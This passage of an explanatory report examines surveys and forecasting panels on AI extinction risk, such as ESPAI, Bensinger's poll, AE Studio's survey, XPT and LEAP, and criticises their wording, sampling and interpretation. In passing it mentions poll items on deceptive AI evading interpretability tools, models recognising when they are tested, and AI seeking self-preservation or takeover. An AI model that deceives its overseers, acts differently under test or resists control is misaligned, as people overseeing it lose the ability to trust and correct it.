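The most extreme wording effect in this field appeared in a survey of the public. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity and surveyed 912 college graduates for comparison. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

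The team then asked the same people a new version of the questions. Respondents saw about ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn will become president of the United States. They then had to complete the phrase "1 in X" for each risk. The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Since 2% is 1 in 50, the estimate for AI had fallen by a factor of 600,000.

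The new version added examples of rare events and also changed the answer format. A cleaner experiment would test these changes separately, giving some people the examples with percentages and others the "1 in X" format without the examples. Karger describes another test in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. When his team removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. He says they may have been badly wrong about the number, or they may only have been trying to express that the risk is very low.

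On the second reading, the number is almost meaningless, and the original 2% may be too. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. In his retelling, an interviewer asked her how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist, then put the chance at about 15%.

If AI researchers answer as the graduates did, ESPAI's 5% could be mostly a product of the percentage format. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives several reasons for doubting this. She argues that someone who believes the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or much more. If 5% really meant a tiny fraction of a percent, it would be unclear what those higher answers meant, and it would be odd for many people to sincerely hold high estimates while hardly anyone sincerely believed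 5%.

She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that nobody has shown answers given as odds to be more accurate. Finally, people who think about AI risk for a long time should come across other rare events and lower their estimates. But in ESPAI, those who had thought about it a lot gave somewhat higher estimates than the rest.

Her first argument is weaker than it looks, because the graduates' median for extinction from any cause was also 5% before it fell to 1 in 15 million. People evidently can write 5% and later accept a far smaller number. The last argument may reverse cause and effect, since people may think about AI risk a lot because they were already worried. Her point about the higher answers is better, since a researcher who writes 50% is unlikely to mean one in a million. Grace and colleagues also suggest that training in mathematics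 may make AI researchers less prone to such large swings, though they allow that a similar effect might occur among them.

An experiment would be better than any of these arguments. In the interview, which Rodriguez and Harris published in September 2024, Karger said his team had not yet tried the odds version on experts or on superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Grace's team could test it cheaply in a future ESPAI by giving the "1 in X" version to a few hundred randomly chosen respondents. This would show whether the format changes researchers' answers, but not which format is more accurate. To find that out, Karger suggests asking about risks whose frequency is known, such as death by lightning, and comparing the answers in each format with the actual figures.

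### Questions that combine several claims

All three extinction questions combine two outcomes, extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace chose the broader wording to include futures that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. As a result, nobody can tell how much of an estimate belongs to each outcome.

The difference can be very large. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous computer scientist who works on alignment at a major AI company put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the chance of permanent human disempowerment at 85%. The figures total more than 100%, so they must overlap, probably because this researcher counts extinction as a form of disempowerment. The same person would presumably have answered about 85% on the ESPAI question. Reporting that answer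 as "an 85% risk of extinction" would more than triple the researcher's estimate of extinction risk.

Respondents also have to decide for themselves what counts as "similarly" severe. Suppose AI systems run the economy and the government, people live long and comfortable lives, and nobody can ever vote the systems out. One researcher might call this permanent disempowerment and another might call it a good outcome. They could agree on how likely such a future is and still give answers fifty percentage points apart. Asking about the two outcomes separately would solve most of the problem, though it would add a question to the survey.

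Arguments are even harder to ask about than outcomes, because a respondent can reject any step. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to the NeurIPS or ICML conferences. Gates presented the argument that highly intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended" and that this is dangerous. According to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates then asked them to say whether the argument seemed valid or invalid.

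Respondents were fairly evenly split, but those who disagreed objected to different things. Some thought that designers would choose objectives that avoid the problem. Others accepted that systems would miss their targets but denied that this was dangerous, saying that alignment need not be perfect or that testing would catch the failures before release. Others expected researchers to solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI. A few pointed out that people aren't aligned with one another either.

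All of these people might tick "invalid" if the only choices were "valid" and "invalid". Yet someone who expects researchers to solve alignment along the way may well consider it a real and difficult problem, and could have rated it "very important" in ESPAI. The word "exactly" probably made the answers harder to interpret. A careful engineer could agree that no complex system does exactly what its designers intended, but not find that alarming. Another could reject the argument only because of the word "dangerous". Their answers would be counted on opposite sides, though both engineers might predict the same behaviour from the same system.

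Many of the interviewees were also new to the subject. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Some worked out their opinions as they talked. Of the 30 who said at some point that AI with roughly human abilities would never arrive, nine also gave an estimate of when it might. A survey would have recorded whichever answer came to mind first as that person's view.

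These interviews are a poor way to estimate how many researchers hold each opinion. The group was small, and Gates asked some questions less often of people who seemed sceptical or frustrated. A conversation with someone who cares about the subject can also be persuasive, and half of the interviewees reported months later that theirs had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Interviews are much better for finding out what people mean by their answers, and Grace's team uses a version of them for that purpose. Before each ESPAI, test respondents explain aloud how they understand the questionnaire as they fill it in. This helps the team fix confusing questions, but it can't remove disagreements about what alignment would have to achieve.

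### Confusing a probability with a share of people

Reporters can misread a survey's results even when its questions are carefully worded. Some press accounts turned ESPAI's median probability of 5% into the claim that 5% of researchers were worried about extinction. The 5% was the median probability that respondents assigned to an event, not the share of respondents who were worried.

A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents answered 5% or higher, as Scientific American correctly reported. If only 5 researchers in 100 saw any risk and the other 95 answered 0%, the median would be 0%. The claim that 5% of researchers are worried is therefore incompatible with the survey result, unless "worried" means something much stronger than giving extinction a 5% chance.

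Five percent of the 2,704 people who answered the question about long-run outcomes would be 135 people, but about 1,570 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so the error is more than tenfold. About 1,030 gave it at least 10%.

The same confusion can make two surveys appear to agree. The London survey's 3% is the share of respondents who consider extinction the worst of AI's dangers, while ESPAI's 5% is a probability estimate, so their closeness is a coincidence. ESPAI has no comparable figure because Grace's team did not ask respondents to choose the worst danger.

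## Surveys of people who work on AI safety

Few ESPAI respondents had thought a great deal about smarter-than-human machines, so an alternative is to ask people who work on AI safety. At least five polls since 2021 have tried to include them. All are small, and because the field has no directory to sample from, each organiser found respondents differently.

### Bensinger's survey of research groups

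In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, sent a two-question survey to about 117 people. According to *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, he wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university centres, in Oxford and Berkeley, passed the survey on to colleagues who worked on long-term AI topics. He received 44 replies, a response rate of about 38%, well above ESPAI's 15%.

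Both questions asked for the probability that the value of the future will be "drastically less than it could have been". In one, the cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the median answer was 20%. In the other, the cause was AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended", which is close to a definition of misalignment, and the median was 30%. The means were about 30% and 40%. Respondents disagreed widely, with one giving about 2% for both questions and another giving 98% and 96%.

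The gap between the two medians makes sense. For the question about research, Bensinger told people to compare our future with one in which humanity made a huge effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working for 200 years before advanced AI arrived. Someone who thought even that effort would not be enough should give a low answer to that question and a high one to the other. One person gave 20% and 90%, explaining that technical research was necessary but so was much else.

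Neither number is a probability of extinction, because a future far better than the present would still count if it fell drastically short of what was possible. One respondent said they had chosen a number between what they would have given for that reading and for outright disaster. Bensinger later said that losing a tenth of humanity's potential would qualify, while others had assumed that "drastically" meant losing most of it.

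The averages also depend on where the respondents worked. On the question about AI systems' behaviour, the mean answer was 80% among the five people who said they worked at MIRI and about 21% among those from OpenAI. Without the five from MIRI, the overall mean would fall from 40% to about 35%.

Another survey of safety and governance researchers from about the same time found much lower estimates. The median estimate among its 75 respondents was a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI, even though the question also covered deliberate misuse, which should have raised the answers. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI. Respondents also had to choose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal, whereas Bensinger let people write any number.

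Bensinger's results also fell short of his own 2017 prediction that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like his survey question about research. Of the 19 respondents who fitted that description, 11 (58%) did. He wrote that opinion had probably shifted since 2017 but that the result also cast some doubt on his prediction.

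### Is alignment research on track?

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, ran the poll that came closest to asking whether researchers will solve alignment. In early 2024 it surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and, separately, about 250 effective altruists. *Survey for alignment researchers* was an anonymous form that took ten to twenty minutes, and the company gave $40 to charity for each eligible response.

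Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One statement was "Current alignment research is on track to solve alignment before we get to AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The most common answer was "somewhat disagree".

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that alignment researchers "generally" do not believe the field is on track. It shows the distribution in a chart but gives no percentages in the text. "Generally" could describe 55% of respondents or 90%, and only the higher figure would be close to a consensus. AE Studio has put the anonymised answers online with the code for its *alignment survey dashboard*, so others can check how many respondents held this view.

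People could disagree with the statement for different reasons. They might think that progress is slow, that it is fast but AGI is very close, or that untried approaches will succeed where "current" research will not. Respondents also doubted that existing research covers the range of plausible approaches, which fits the last reason. Berg and colleagues take both results as support for pursuing neglected approaches. AE Studio, as they acknowledge, pursues such approaches itself, so it had some interest in the finding.

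On a separate item, respondents were more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they had expected their colleagues to be. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, which would give the research more time.

It is uncertain how well these answers represent the field. AE Studio recruited nearly all respondents through a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI alignment. Nobody knows how many alignment researchers saw the post and ignored it, so the survey has no response rate, and its non-response bias can't be bounded the way ESPAI's can.

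One reader of AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* had started the questionnaire and given up. He found it long and much of it uninteresting, since it also included questions on personality and moral attitudes. He suspected that those who finished were mostly junior people who valued their time less, and that many of the "organisation leaders" among them led small, informal groups.

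AE Studio answered that about 80% of the respondents were receiving funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. It also listed employers that respondents had named, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, but this shows only that at least one person from each replied. The same survey also found that most respondents were under 30 and about 60% had been in the field for less than two years, which supports the critic's case.

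Respondents could choose which charity received their $40 donation, and 37 of the 93 whose choices AE Studio reports picked AI Safety Camp, a programme for people entering the field. This could mean that many respondents had come through the programme. AE Studio pointed out that the camp had recently said publicly that it was short of money, which could also explain the choice.

### Predicting what colleagues think

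AE Studio also asked respondents to predict how the alignment community would rate each statement, much as the 2022 survey of NLP researchers had done. Comparing these predictions with the actual answers should show how accurately researchers judge opinion in their own field.

Respondents predicted their colleagues' research priorities well. They correctly expected the most enthusiasm for evaluations, which test what models can and will do, and interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside them. Practical methods for training and correcting today's models ranked next, followed by getting AI systems to do alignment research, and then theoretical work.

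Respondents were worse at predicting their colleagues' views on timing. Most did not expect AGI within five years, yet they predicted that most of their colleagues would. They also wrongly expected the community to see capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more powerful, as incompatible with alignment research. But respondents tended to reject the statements that the two are "mutually exclusive goals" and that nobody should do alignment research that might advance capabilities. Two people complained that these items were unclear, so the wording may explain part of the mismatch.

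AE Studio's explanation is that researchers think capabilities are already advancing too quickly for alignment work to speed them up much. This is a guess, because the survey did not ask for reasons. A simpler possibility is that people infer the community's opinions from its most vocal members, and that those who expect AGI soon, or who want to avoid capabilities work entirely, write more about their views. Research priorities are easier to observe, since anyone can see which papers their colleagues publish.

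These predictions may not have been wrong, however. Respondents predicted the views of the whole community, but AE Studio compared their predictions with the views of the 125 or so people who filled in the form. If staff at the leading AI companies expected AGI sooner than others did and seldom replied, the predictions may have been right about the community even though they didn't match the sample. The comparison can't distinguish mistaken predictions from an unrepresentative sample, although Bensinger's failed forecast about a different question suggests that insiders do misjudge their colleagues.

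### Who counts as an alignment researcher?

People who think the danger from AI is small seldom go into AI safety. If 100 of 1,000 machine-learning researchers were seriously worried, and 20% of the worried and 1% of the others moved into AI safety, the field would have 29 members, 20 of them worried. A survey of the field would find 69% worried, compared with 10% of the population they came from, even if nobody had changed their mind.

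Inviting everyone in machine learning avoids this filter but brings in people who have never studied the question. Severin Field tried to measure how many in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and got 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and only 9% were safety researchers, most of whom he found through a Cambridge fellowship programme on AI safety.

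Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average answers to five of them were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
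| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

All three groups answered the same questions at the same time, so neither wording nor date can explain the gaps between them. But the column for safety researchers probably represents seven people, because all of its averages, including those for the other four statements, are multiples of one-seventh (11/7 rounds to 1.57 and 33/7 to 4.71). The gaps are too wide to dismiss, but such a small sample, drawn mostly from one fellowship, can't show what the field as a whole believes.

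Field presents the last statement in the table as a point of consensus because 77% of all respondents agreed with it. But 43% also agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% of them agreed with both. Someone can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still want engineers to keep it in mind, so agreeing with the last statement commits a respondent to little.

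Field's main finding is that many respondents were unfamiliar with AI safety concepts, and that those who knew them worried more. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew it only by name. The same was true of 63% for instrumental convergence, the term for Russell's point about AI systems seeking resources and self-preservation. Only 15% of respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

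He suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is fairly weak. People may have worried about AI risk before they learned about the research, as may also be true of the ESPAI respondents who had thought most about the subject. A person can also have considered and rejected an argument without knowing its technical name. The correlations are often small, too. For example, familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

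The survey also included a small experiment in which Field randomly gave respondents one of four short texts, then asked them to respond to the same statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, and he found no significant effect. If respondents were sceptical mainly because they had not encountered the arguments, the warnings would probably have changed their opinions more, but a text that takes under five minutes to read is a weak test.

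Survey results depend on whom the organisers count as an alignment researcher, even among people who describe themselves that way. A reader who filtered AE Studio's data found that about 55% of those who had published a paper supported a pause, compared with about 75% of those who had not. He asked which group the analysis should rely on. There is no neutral answer, because publication is a reasonable sign of expertise but some experts have not published.

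A panel of named experts avoids the problem of anonymous, possibly junior respondents, but whoever picks the panel can unintentionally decide the outcome. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about every being that can suffer, ran two rounds of polls on disputed questions in 2026. For the second round, CaML announced a panel of 15 alignment researchers. CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* reports the answers of 14 of them, along with 1,444 votes from readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, an average of about 96 votes on each of 15 statements.

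The panel and the readers disagreed most about whether additional work on "s-risks" (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) matters more than additional work on existential risks. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel averaged +1.2 and the readers −1.2. Howie Lempel, who commented on the report, counted about five panellists who mainly study animal welfare or the possible sentience of AI, and at least two more who focus particularly on suffering. He doubted anyone would say that close to half of core alignment researchers work on such subjects. CaML called the criticism fair and had already listed the panel's slant among the report's caveats, though near the end.

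The panel and the readers also differed on whether deceptive AI systems will evade interpretability tools. Of the readers, 84% agreed that they will, while the panel was close to evenly split, with an average of +0.4. Several panellists said the answer depended on details such as how the system's developers had trained it.

Vague statements make these results even harder to use. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* listed a poll on the claim that benchmarks will become useless as models learn to recognise when someone is testing them. One reader objected that his answer could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how many benchmarks the claim covered, how useless they would become and by when. CaML clarified some statements, but it also told people to treat the scale as a probability, so an answer of 50% could mean either a considered view or no idea.

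One statement in the first round of *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (2026) was that robust alignment requires intervening during pretraining, the long initial phase of a model's training. Michael Dickens replied that he expected no current approach to work and that the eventual solution would look completely different. The organisers had intended people who think a new paradigm is necessary to choose "disagree". That would group the most pessimistic respondents with researchers who think later training is enough to make a model safe.

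### The summit's 25%

The highest recent estimate comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in existential risk. The organisers polled attendees in February 2026 and published results for the 59 who agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, five times the median of the machine-learning authors in ESPAI.

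The fairest comparison is with the ESPAI question that had a time limit:

| | Machine-learning authors | Summit attendees |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Autumn 2023 | February 2026 |
| Respondents | 655 | 59 |
| Cause | Future AI advances | Any |
| Time limit | Within 100 years | Before 2100 |
| Outcome | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Extinction or "permanent human disempowerment" |
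| Median | 5% | 25% |
| Mean | 14% | 34% |

Two of the differences in wording should have raised the summit's number. The summit's question did not mention AI, so nuclear war and engineered pandemics counted too. One attendee said that full extinction was hard and that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war. The question also left out the word "severe", and attendees differed on whether to count a future in which AI systems ran things but preserved human values. One put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The earlier deadline should have lowered the summit's number slightly.

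The choice of respondents probably explains most of the fivefold gap, although the two polls differ in too many ways to work out its exact share. Two years of rapid progress in AI may also have raised estimates, but estimates among people who work on AI risk were already high in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when Bensinger's respondents gave medians of 20% and 30%. ESPAI's median for an extremely bad outcome was also the same in 2016 and 2023.

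The attendees also disagreed with one another. Their published answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave at least 70%.

Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted the field to put more effort into the risk of people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent dictatorship. The average response very slightly favored less effort on takeover by misaligned AI. Only 15% chose technical safety research as one of up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, ranking it tenth of fourteen.

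The poll asked about the next unit of effort, and some respondents probably took this to mean a bigger budget for everything while others divided up a fixed one. It did not ask how well alignment is going, so the results don't show that respondents consider it nearly solved. In memos for the event, some attendees argued that alignment could be solvable and that developers had largely dealt with worrying behaviour in recent models. Others held that current models are misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's existence if the models were more capable.

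Critics objected to the poll soon after the organisers published it. One wrote that the organisers had favoured a single intellectual cluster in their invitations, which he guessed accounted for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Prominent members of this cluster had written memos urging more work on human takeovers, which the organisers placed near the top of the reading list. The organisers then polled the readers and presented the results as the views of "leaders and key thinkers". He thought the poll mostly amplified existing voices.

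The organiser who replied accepted that the guest list favoured people with certain beliefs, given the subject of the event, and that some people had read the memos before they answered. But he said that the organisers had soon begun ranking memos by attendees' votes, and that many attendees would have formed their views on priorities earlier. He thought it likely that many had also completed the survey before reading much, though he did not have full data. The objection about memos is strongest for the result on human takeovers, because that was the subject of the memos. It matters less for the 25% figure, since people who work on existential risk have usually settled on a rough number long before a conference. Comparing early responses with late ones would help show whether the memos influenced the answers.

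Another critic named five groups he thought were outside the dominant cluster, including MIRI, academic machine learning and the campaign for a pause in AI development. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five had decent representation. The critic was more concerned about the word "leaders". He thought each group has only a few real thought leaders, so a poll of everyone at such an event averages their opinions with those of many less influential people. He suggested judging a guest list by whether it includes the sharpest critics of the prevailing view.

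### Estimates people hold back

All these polls depend on respondents reporting what they believe, which some have described as difficult. In the discussion of Bensinger's results, one researcher recalled two conversations with people who might be put off by high probabilities of very powerful AI arriving within ten years. The researcher realised only afterwards that the probabilities they had given were unusually low. The researcher had also felt uneasy filling in a survey in August 2020, because it meant putting 65% on claims that respected colleagues would probably put at 10%, but entered the honest figures anyway, believing the survey was anonymous.

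Bensinger thought such pressure was common. He wrote that someone who calls a danger unlikely but worth attention sounds like a careful scientist, while someone who calls it likely risks sounding like a crackpot. Some may also keep quiet for fear of starting a panic.

If Bensinger is right, anonymous surveys should produce higher numbers than public statements, as his own survey did. A reader who had collected about 15 earlier estimates, most of them public, ranked its results around fourth highest. But the reader also pointed out that three other anonymous surveys had produced notably lower numbers than Bensinger's, so anonymity can't be the whole explanation.

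Pressure can also push the published estimates up. Bensinger warned that his respondents knew he considered the risk high and may have wanted to please him. At the summit, attendees could keep their answers out of the published data. The lowest published answer was 5%, but someone who put the risk at 1% might have withheld their answer because they felt awkward giving it at an event about existential risk.

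## Forecasting panels that let experts argue and revise

The organisers of a forecasting panel recruit a fixed group of people, ask for written reasons as well as numbers, show members one another's arguments and let them revise their answers. In a survey, by contrast, someone can put the risk of extinction at 5% without giving a reason or hearing an objection. An established type of panel is the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see feedback on the group's answers and then answer again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies on AI from 2014 to 2024. Delphi panels aim for consensus, so some of the agreement they reach may come from people giving in.

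The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the two best-known panels on AI, pays forecasters for accuracy. One common way to do this is with the Brier score, which gives a forecaster who assigns an event probability *r* a penalty of (1 − *r*)² if it happens and *r*² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the true chance is *p* therefore expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*², which is smallest when *r* = *p*. For example, a person who believes the chance is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 if they say 30% and 0.25 if they say 10%. Forecasters can therefore expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe, provided that the question is resolved while they are still alive to be paid.

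### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate, and everyone forecast again afterwards.

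Teams wrote up the main arguments on each side, and the institute gave prizes for well-reasoned written explanations. It couldn't wait until 2100 to score the long-range forecasts, so it used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters and earned more for coming close.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

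| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The general existential-risk experts gave an even higher median estimate, a 4.75% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. "Extinction" here included any fall in the human population below 5,000, but not AI systems ruling over billions of living people. The ESPAI question also covered that kind of disempowerment, so its 5% isn't directly comparable.

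The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was nearly eight times the superforecasters', and debate did little to change this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months "neither side materially moved the other's views". According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few of even the most active participants changed their minds.

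Much of the debate was about whether AI could kill everyone even if it tried. Doubters argued that millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. Others answered that engineered diseases or unknown technologies might do it, and that an AI might have to succeed only once. Participants also disagreed about alignment. Some expected the growing field of AI safety, perhaps with help from AI systems, to keep the risk down, while others thought the field was falling behind AI development.

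Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive seems to explain only part of the gap. In a questionnaire after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming AGI had arrived by 2070. The estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts, so the experts' estimate was still six times as high, down from nine. The comparison is rough because the later question did not specify that AI had to cause the extinction.

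The two sides were much closer on what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among efforts against different threats to humanity. Superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity. This may be because they considered work on AI underfunded.

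Participants' accounts suggest that the four months of debate were a weaker test of whether argument can produce agreement than their length implies. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the question, and that their team was "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another doubted that comment threads were adequate for such complex subjects and had wanted to set up calls. A third suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn. In the same discussion, a reader gave the dropout rates as 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, which would mean that many experts missed part of the debate.

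About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A tournament with different AI experts might have started with a smaller gap between the two groups' forecasts.

### Searching for the questions that divide people

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller and more focused exchange, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. It chose 22 people because they disagreed. The concerned participants, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups looked for "cruxes", nearer-term questions whose answers would change their minds about the longer-term risk.

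Useful cruxes are hard to find because they have to bring the two groups' estimates closer together. Suppose that an AI system showing some dangerous ability in the next few years would raise the concerned group's estimate from 20% to 25% and the sceptics' from 0.12% to 1%. Both groups would have learned something, but the gap between them would have grown from about 20 percentage points to 24. One of the best cruxes that participants found would be expected to narrow the original gap by only about one point.

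The two groups were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics mostly doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe this century, but they did not think it was safe. Reporting only the 0.12% leaves out their longer-term concern.

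### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts five or six forecasting questions to the same people about once a month and will run for at least three years. To recruit experts, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues drew up lists of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, using sources such as citation counts, top-rated conference papers and the staff of leading companies and think tanks (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Invitees could recommend others. In the first three surveys, 339 experts took part, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

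The lists eventually contained 4,013 names, and 280 of those people completed a survey. If the institute wrote to all of them, the response rate was about 7%, half of ESPAI's in 2023. But LEAP is also far more work for experts, who spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey. They can earn $2,000 a year, plus prizes for accuracy and for well-argued reasons.

LEAP's team also checked whether the affiliations of respondents differed from those of invitees, which ESPAI could not learn from citation counts. Among the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. The team's main results hardly changed when it gave more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, which is good evidence that effective altruists did not drive the results. As with ESPAI, the people who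 joined may still differ from those who declined in ways the team could not observe.

LEAP's experts and superforecasters mostly agree, unlike those in the XPT, and forecasts do not differ systematically between its computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers. But the early waves covered topics such as electricity use and working hours, not extinction. Individual experts also disagree a good deal. Murphy and colleagues estimate that differences between experts account for 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other 49%.

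In an early result, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert in its LEAP survey saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* pointed out that the question was actually what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. A panelist should answer 23% if certain that 23% of colleagues will say so, but also if they see a 23% chance that all of them will and a 77% chance that none will. The same answer can therefore come from someone who expects a lasting split or someone who expects a consensus but doesn't know which. The institute corrected the wording, and its *Introducing LEAP* now gives the figure as a share of panelists.

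LEAP asks the same people again, unlike ESPAI, where a change between years may come from a change in who replied. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and repeated a question from the summer of 2025. Panelists estimated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity.

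Over nine months of fast progress in AI, the average forecast rose slightly among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely grew from 38% to 53%. Across both groups, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one level, and the other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer.

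In Wave 8, experts also forecast AGI, defined as affordable AI that outperforms about nine in ten professionals at nearly all desk work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happens. The question was new, so there are no earlier forecasts to compare.

Some of LEAP's forecasts can be checked long before 2100. In wave 8, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In an earlier wave, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of experts gave more than 81%,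 and another quarter gave less than 30%. Under the Brier score, the penalty for a forecast of 81% is about 0.04 if the event happens and 0.66 if it doesn't, while the penalty for a forecast of 30% is 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it doesn't.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports wave 9 of the panel, which covered large-scale danger. The median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, by 2100, at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Two experts could therefore agree about the danger in each scenario and still give very different overall estimates because they expect different rates of progress. Asking about each scenario separately reveals this source of disagreement.

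### An audience before and after a talk

Opinions can move much faster than they did in either panel. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions. The audience filled in the same anonymous survey before and after. Its main question was taken from ESPAI and concerned extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded".

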